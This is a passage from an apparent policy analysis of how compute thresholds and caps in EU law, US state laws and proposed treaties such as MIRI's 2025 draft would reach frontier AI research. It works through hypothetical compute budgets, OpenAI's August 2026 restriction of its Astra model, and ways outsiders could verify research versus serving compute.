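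Compute thresholds work least well when a model's capability doesn't match its training compute. GPT-5 may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, although it was better than GPT-4.5, and a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can also stay below the threshold. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The state definitions have no such exceptions, but California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update them. It must consider how simple a definition is, whether outsiders can verify it and how early a developer can know that it applies.

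Verification is also harder than defenders of the thresholds suggest. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to check the training runs that developers declare and to find those they don't. It also calls for standard methods of estimating compute, since this is harder for models with complex designs.

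*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a stricter version of this approach that would count all the compute a project used. It criticizes guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would let developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. The paper would exclude existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society, so that testing a model for dangers wouldn't move a company closer to the threshold. It also asks developers for itemized reports.

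Counting whole projects instead of only final runs would put GPT-4o above the state threshold. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on experiments per dollar of final training in 2024. At that ratio, a project would use 5.7 times as much compute as its final run if experiments achieved half the final run's utilization. GPT-4o's final run used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole project would total about 1.3 × 10^26.

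That figure is correct only if each model is assigned a share of the experiments in proportion to its size. Experiments often serve several models or none, and a company could assign them to whichever project is furthest below the threshold. The Commission avoids this problem by excluding exploratory research, but that leaves out most of the compute.

### Regulating the company instead

In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating frontier AI through the company that develops it instead of through individual models. How companies divide research compute supports part of their case. If nine-tenths of research spending goes to something other than final runs, a rule that applies to the company can cover work that no single-run threshold would reach. Such a rule would not require assigning experiments to models, and the company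 couldn't escape it by dividing its research into smaller runs.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the group of large developers. The amended definition does not include the distillation rule.

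Even the first version counted only spending on frontier models, so it would have excluded most experiments. Which spending a law counts can determine which companies it covers. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent roughly $30 million on final runs over a year but well over $100 million on research compute. A $100 million threshold would cover both companies if it counted all research compute, but neither if it counted only final runs. OpenAI would exceed it either way.

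A revenue test is easier to apply, since a company knows its previous year's revenue and auditors check the figure. But revenue is a poor measure of research. MiniMax and Z.ai were far below the $500 million line in 2025, although they spent several times their revenue on research compute. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would also be below the line, however much research it did. A company that cheaply copies a leader's abilities can fall below both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, which is the best argument for keeping a test based on the model itself.

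A test based on research spending would fit the purpose better, but it would depend on companies' accounts, which are kept in different ways. A company near the threshold could record inference done for research under another category to stay below it. Google and Meta would have to separate their AI laboratories' spending from the rest of the company's. A law could require a standard breakdown, but someone would have to write the standard and audit companies against it.

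The state laws combine the two approaches by applying the revenue test only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a hundred models just below that threshold would have none of these duties. If a company does qualify, its duties concern its frontier models. For example, OpenAI's safety framework has to cover the use of a frontier model as a coding agent, but not the thousands of small models that the agent might train.

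Much of the dispute about triggers is therefore about what the duties cover. A company-level trigger determines which companies have duties, but research is covered only if those duties include it. California could drop the 10^26 test for companies with more than $500 million in revenue and still miss trial runs if the framework continued to apply only to frontier models. A model-based trigger, by contrast, could lead to a duty to describe all experiments, since having trained even one frontier model is enough to identify the companies that run most experiments.

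In existing law, the duties on internal use come closest to regulating research. They apply to what a model does inside the company, whether or not customers ever see it, and a growing share of research compute goes to such use. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside auditor to check whether large developers have followed their frameworks and to assess their internal controls. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably needed and may not have a financial interest in the company.

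These duties still depend heavily on the company's own judgment. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so what the state learns depends on what the company chooses to assess under the framework it wrote. California also lets the developer set a different reporting schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to any change. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three state laws requires a company to report how much compute its experiments use.

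## Which compute caps would reach AI research

A compute cap could apply to a single training run, to a company's total use, or to one kind of work, such as research. Final training runs take a small part of research compute, so a cap on the largest runs could leave most research unaffected. A cap on total use would put pressure on all of the company's research.

### Four caps on a company with 100 units

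Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a year, divided roughly as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024: 7 for final training runs, 64 for experiments and 29 for customer inference. Research, which includes both final training runs and experiments, takes 71 units. For simplicity, suppose also that the 7 units go to a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4.5's.

A cap that halved this run would free 3.5 units, enough for about 5% more experiments. The company's next flagship model might be weaker, but its researchers would have as much compute as before. California would impose roughly this cap if it banned training runs above its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

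A lower cap on the size of runs would start to block experiments. The number blocked would depend on the size of the trials, which companies do not publish. In the invented example of testing ideas in stages, trials ran at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final run's size, and the largest trials used most of the compute. Dividing the 64 units in the same proportions gives 7 for small trials, 16 for medium ones and 41 for large ones.

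| Limit on a single run | Runs above the limit | Research units in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | The final run | 7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | The final run and large trials | 48 |
| 10^24 FLOP | The final run, large trials and medium trials | 64 |
| 10^23 FLOP | All runs | 71 |

Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP raises the share of research compute it affects from a tenth to two-thirds. The company would still have its chips, so at the lower limit it could move the 48 units to small and medium trials and run three times as many of those trials. How much this slowed research would depend on how well small trials can replace large ones, which is disputed.

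A company cannot avoid a cap on total use by moving compute between activities. A 20% cut leaves it with 80 of its 100 units. If it spreads the cut evenly, research and serving each lose 20%. If it protects serving, research loses all 20 units, or 28% of its compute. If it also protected the final training run, experiments would lose 31% of their compute. If it protected research instead, it would lose more than two-thirds of its serving capacity and much of the revenue that pays for research.

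A cap on research compute alone forces the company to cut research. If a government halved the 71 units of research compute, the company could move the other 35.5 units to serving, raising it from 29 units to 64.5. That would be worth doing only if customers wanted the extra capacity.

A cap on internal inference alone would reach much less compute. Rollouts, synthetic data, evaluations and staff use are all part of the 71 units. Based on OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2024, they might take about 8, so halving them would free about 4. Coding agents alone probably took no more than about 3% of OpenAI's compute in August 2026. Limiting them might still slow research more than their share of compute suggests, because by then agents were working three hours for every hour of human labor in the research organization.

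Such a cap would also need to specify whether monitoring counts toward it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If monitoring counted toward a cap of 8 units, the company would have about 6.7 left for the work itself, and each extra check would reduce that further.

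#### From compute to the pace of research

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so cutting compute to a quarter would halve the pace. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose this relationship for a scenario and did not estimate it from data. The last column of the table applies it to the example.

| Cap | Final runs | Experiments | Serving | Pace of research |
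|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 64 | 29 | 100% |
| Largest run halved, freed compute goes to experiments | 3.5 | 67.5 | 29 | 100% |
| Total cut by 20%, spread evenly | 5.6 | 51.2 | 23.2 | 89% |
| Total cut by 20%, serving protected | 5 | 46 | 29 | 85% |
| Research cut by half, freed compute goes to serving | 3.5 | 32 | 64.5 | 71% |

The square-root rule depends only on total research compute, so it predicts no effect from halving the largest run. It would leave out anything researchers can learn only from a full-size run.

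Companies also add chips quickly, which shortens any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same square-root rule for a period of 18 months, during which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. Total compute doubles every six months, so the capacity for research doubles every twelve. Halving the compute for research delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The figure follows from

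months needed = 12 × log₂[1 + √r × (2^(18/12) − 1)]

where r is the factor by which the cap divides research compute. The expression 2^(18/12) − 1 is proportional to the research that the company would complete in 18 months at full speed. With r = 2, the work takes 22.1 months. If compute did not grow, it would take 25.5.

As a company's compute grows, the effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits research to a share of that compute or to a fixed amount. If compute doubles every six months and the cap halves the usual research share, the company returns to its original amount of research compute after six months, though it still has half of what it would have had without the cap. A cap fixed in chips or FLOP at half the starting amount becomes more restrictive over time, and after a year the company would have an eighth of the research compute it had planned.

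*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how far growth in compute can offset a delay. A company that normally spends half its compute on capability research and starts a year late can do its planned research with an eighth of its compute, because it now has four times as many chips. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, with much more compute left for other work.

#### The same caps at Anthropic

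In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for research and at most 34% for serving. If its final training runs took 10% to 23% of research compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, they used 7% to 15% of the total.

If Anthropic's final training runs were a single run, halving it would free enough compute for 6% to 15% more experiments. A 20% cut in total compute would reduce research compute by 30% if Anthropic kept the amount used to serve customers unchanged. Halving research compute would let it nearly double serving, and it probably could have sold the extra capacity, since customers were waiting for it. The results for OpenAI in 2024 are similar because research takes a similar share of compute at both companies.

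### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted Astra

The one observed case comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models. The container service it had shut down on July 20 was running again, with tighter controls. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy.

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it required the model to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI studied. Allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

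These percentages imply that, before the restriction, roughly 25 of every 100 chips in these workloads were used for Astra-class models and 75 for other models. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 87 for other models, and 2 or 3 were idle or no longer in the workloads studied.

OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models, and that colleagues described doing so. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute moved rather than stopped, and treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work.

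The evidence is thin because it covers only one week at one company, which chose what to measure and published the results itself. OpenAI's security rule restricted where a model could run, but nothing limited the company's total compute or its research compute. The figures cover only reinforcement learning workloads, so they leave out pre-training and serving.

The 59.2% fall was also from an unusually low starting point, because earlier restrictions had already reduced Astra's allocation. Most of the compute that Astra used in these workloads from July 20 to August 6 went to testing new safety and security measures rather than to ordinary research.

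OpenAI also did not measure whether the replacement work was as valuable. Its researchers presumably thought the Astra work more useful, since the company had given Astra those chips. The restriction delayed some important work. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to meet the new security standard, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

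The case supports the assumption that when a limit on one model frees compute, a company uses it for other research. It provides little evidence about a cap on research as a whole, because the company would then have no other research to move the chips to.

### Proposals to cap runs, research or total use

Writers on AI policy have proposed limits of each kind, but so far none is law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Newer proposals focus more on research, partly because better algorithms weaken any limit on training.

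#### The 2025 draft treaty

The most detailed draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers the development of superintelligence likely to end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its terms for a coalition led by the United States and China:

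- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval, from inspectors for both the United States and China. The developer has to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents have to be in declared facilities, where the coalition monitors how the owners use them.
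- Members ban research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The treaty's limit on runs is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the state thresholds. At 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run that size costs about $1.9 million. By Epoch's midpoint estimates, even GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models of 2024, exceeded the limit. In the 100-unit example, the treaty would ban the final run and the large and medium trials, and require approval for every small trial.

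The treaty's definition of a training run also covers research that legal thresholds miss. It includes any process that optimizes a model's parameters, such as reinforcement learning and large-scale searches for the best training settings. Such a search consists of many trial runs, so a batch of small experiments could apparently count as one run and together exceed the limit. Running a finished model does not count as training.

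Limiting only the size of training runs would still allow a lot of research. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI probably spent on experiments in 2024 would have paid for about 2,400 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year if nothing interrupts the trend. At that rate, after two years, a model trained at the limit would match one that takes nine times as much compute today. This expected progress is their main reason for proposing to ban the research as well.

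Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance with the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, without relying on chip counts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) informally estimates that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. It also predicts that AI systems will do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time such an agreement takes effect. Monitoring those systems intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

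Companies could keep serving existing models on monitored chips. The draft would also let the coalition limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up enough to break out of the agreement quickly. That provision comes closest to a cap on total compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the agreement, and they suggest introducing it in stages.

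#### Floors on serving and safety work

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made the proposal aimed most directly at research compute. Its *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government set minimum shares for other uses instead of a maximum for research. In its example, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results and code it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for developing more capable models, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

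Our example company would have to raise serving from 29 units to 70 and cut capability research from as much as 71 units to 5. Anthropic would have to roughly double its serving and do about six times as much safety research. In a sample week of July 2026, safety took about 6% of its research compute, or 4 of every 100 units of its total compute. Anthropic counted safety research conservatively, and the research would have to meet the publication rule.

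Under the formula above, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would lengthen the 18-month period to 33 months. The AI Futures Project expects the safety work to advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% of compute into capability research would, which reduces the total to 28 months. Most of the added time would come while models were still relatively weak, which the AI Futures Project counts as a drawback because it considers the later stages more dangerous.

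The same article describes three other options. A temporary pause would require a company to use all its compute for outside customers or leave it idle. Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would not cap compute, but in August 2026 it would have limited researchers to models from the previous autumn or earlier. Even in January 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. The last option, which the AI Futures Project likes best in principle, would cap each company's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors.

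The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a more cautious proposal the same month. Under it, the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. The proposal doesn't specify an amount of compute, so its effect on the 100 units would depend on the thresholds the government set. The institute opposes a ban on new data centers, which would limit total compute and leave less for useful services as well as for research.

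| Proposal | Final training runs | Experiments | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Banned or subject to approval above 10^22 FLOP, with a separate ban on some research | Allowed for existing models on monitored chips |
| AI Futures Project, pause | Stopped | Stopped | All compute that the company uses |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | At most 5% of compute, together with capability experiments | The same 5%, plus at least 25% for published safety research | At least 70% of compute |
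| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | No limit on size | No limit on size, but only older models may help | No limit |
| Institute for Progress | Depends on the risk thresholds | Depends on the risk thresholds | Encouraged |

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a cap would deprive people of useful AI services. This is a strong objection to cutting total compute, but the minimum shares would increase the compute available to customers. Customers would still get weaker models than they would without the rule.

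Gan's paper on risk ceilings estimates what customers would lose under a stricter plan. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its usual development path and uses the spare compute for more safety work. In a scenario where racing ahead has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the plan cuts that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all the value of the first two years. If safety research turns out to be more productive, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss pauses development for 7.5 months and gives up 4.1% of the five-year value. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

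Another objection is that a cap on research compute would also slow safety research. A rule can exempt safety research or give it a minimum share, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment when it moved its Astra workloads into more secure environments. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research, because much research improves both safety and capabilities.

The AI Futures Project would have companies publish their safety research, since a company gains little from presenting capability research as safety research if it has to share the results with every competitor. But companies may then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to the models they sell. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it as regulators learn what works.

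Foreign competition limits how long any national cap could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take only about six months.

An agreement between the two countries would last longer, but it would become harder to maintain as their unused compute grew. In Gan's example of a pause, the time the trailing country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to under 6 over two years, which leaves its rival less time to respond to cheating. On Gan's assumptions about what each country stands to gain, both would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, and doubling it would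 leave no workable agreement.

### Could outsiders tell research from serving?

Each kind of cap requires different evidence. To enforce a cap on total use, inspectors need to count chips and check how long they run. For a cap on single runs, they need to know which chips work together and for how long. A cap on research alone is harder to check, because inspectors would need to know the purpose of the work.

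Company accounts are the easiest evidence to get. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes separating compute from labor in a company's research spending as straightforward, and suggests that standard tax definitions of research could make the figures comparable across companies. Auditors could use these figures to check a yearly limit on research spending. But accounts come out months after the work, depend on what each company chooses to call research, and would show little about individual runs.

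Cloud providers' records could help enforce caps on total use, since a provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Many providers already collect some information about their customers' workloads. But a company may use several suppliers, as Anthropic does, and Google runs its own chips. A provider may also see that a customer's chips are busy but not know what the results are for.

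Auditors inside a company could learn much more. The AI Futures Project recommends giving them the same access as a privileged employee, so that they could check the company's claims about its compute use against its internal records. Interviews with whistleblowers would add another check, and the project thinks the interviews might even be enough if penalties were harsh. The auditors would need to understand the company's systems and remain independent of it, and companies would have to trust them with trade secrets.

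Monitoring chips directly would reduce the need for trust, which matters most between rival countries. Inspectors could measure power use, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of declared jobs to check whether the results match. With 2025 algorithms, training requires much faster links between chips than inference does, so slower links could restrict a data center to inference.

This would help enforce a ban on training, but it would not separate serving users from research, because research also uses inference. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research, so their proposed agreement focuses on training. They warn that controls on inference would be more invasive.

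| Evidence | Total compute | Size of a run | Research or serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Yes, in dollars and after a delay | No | Roughly, using the company's own categories |
| Cloud providers' records | Yes, for rented chips | Partly | Weak |
| Auditors inside the company | Yes | Yes | Probably, if they can see what the company does with the output |
| Monitoring at the chips | Yes, at monitored sites | Partly | Can help separate training from inference, but not one use of inference from another |

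Rollouts and synthetic data are the main reason research is hard to separate from serving. When a model solves a programming problem, the operations are nearly the same whether the solution goes to a customer, a reinforcement learning grader or a training dataset. An inspector could tell the purpose only from where the problem came from and how the answer was used. Reinforcement learning also alternates between generating text and training on it, so an inspector who sorted work by type of operation would split one research job between two categories.

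The amounts are large enough to matter for a cap. Reinforcement learning took 17% of the chip-hours for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, and the same share of the example's 71 research units would be 12 units. If generating rollouts took between a third and two-thirds of that time, 4 to 8 units could count as either training or inference, about as many as the final run uses. Generating synthetic data would add to this.

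Some inference serves both customers and research. A customer's conversation with a model becomes research material if the company later trains on the record. To keep the two uses separate, the AI Futures Project would bar companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. Companies would then lose useful information about how their models fail.

The minimum share for outside inference would spare inspectors from classifying every research job. They would check how much compute went to real customers, whose requests and payments leave records, and treat the rest as the company's own use. They would still have to inspect the safety research and, for the nine-month rule, decide which uses of a model assisted AI research.

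Auditing could begin before secure on-chip monitoring is ready. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, relying on auditors and penalties. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a competent government trying to defeat them, though less secure versions could be possible in months. The Institute for Progress has proposed that government and industry build test facilities and a fully verifiable data center to speed up this work.
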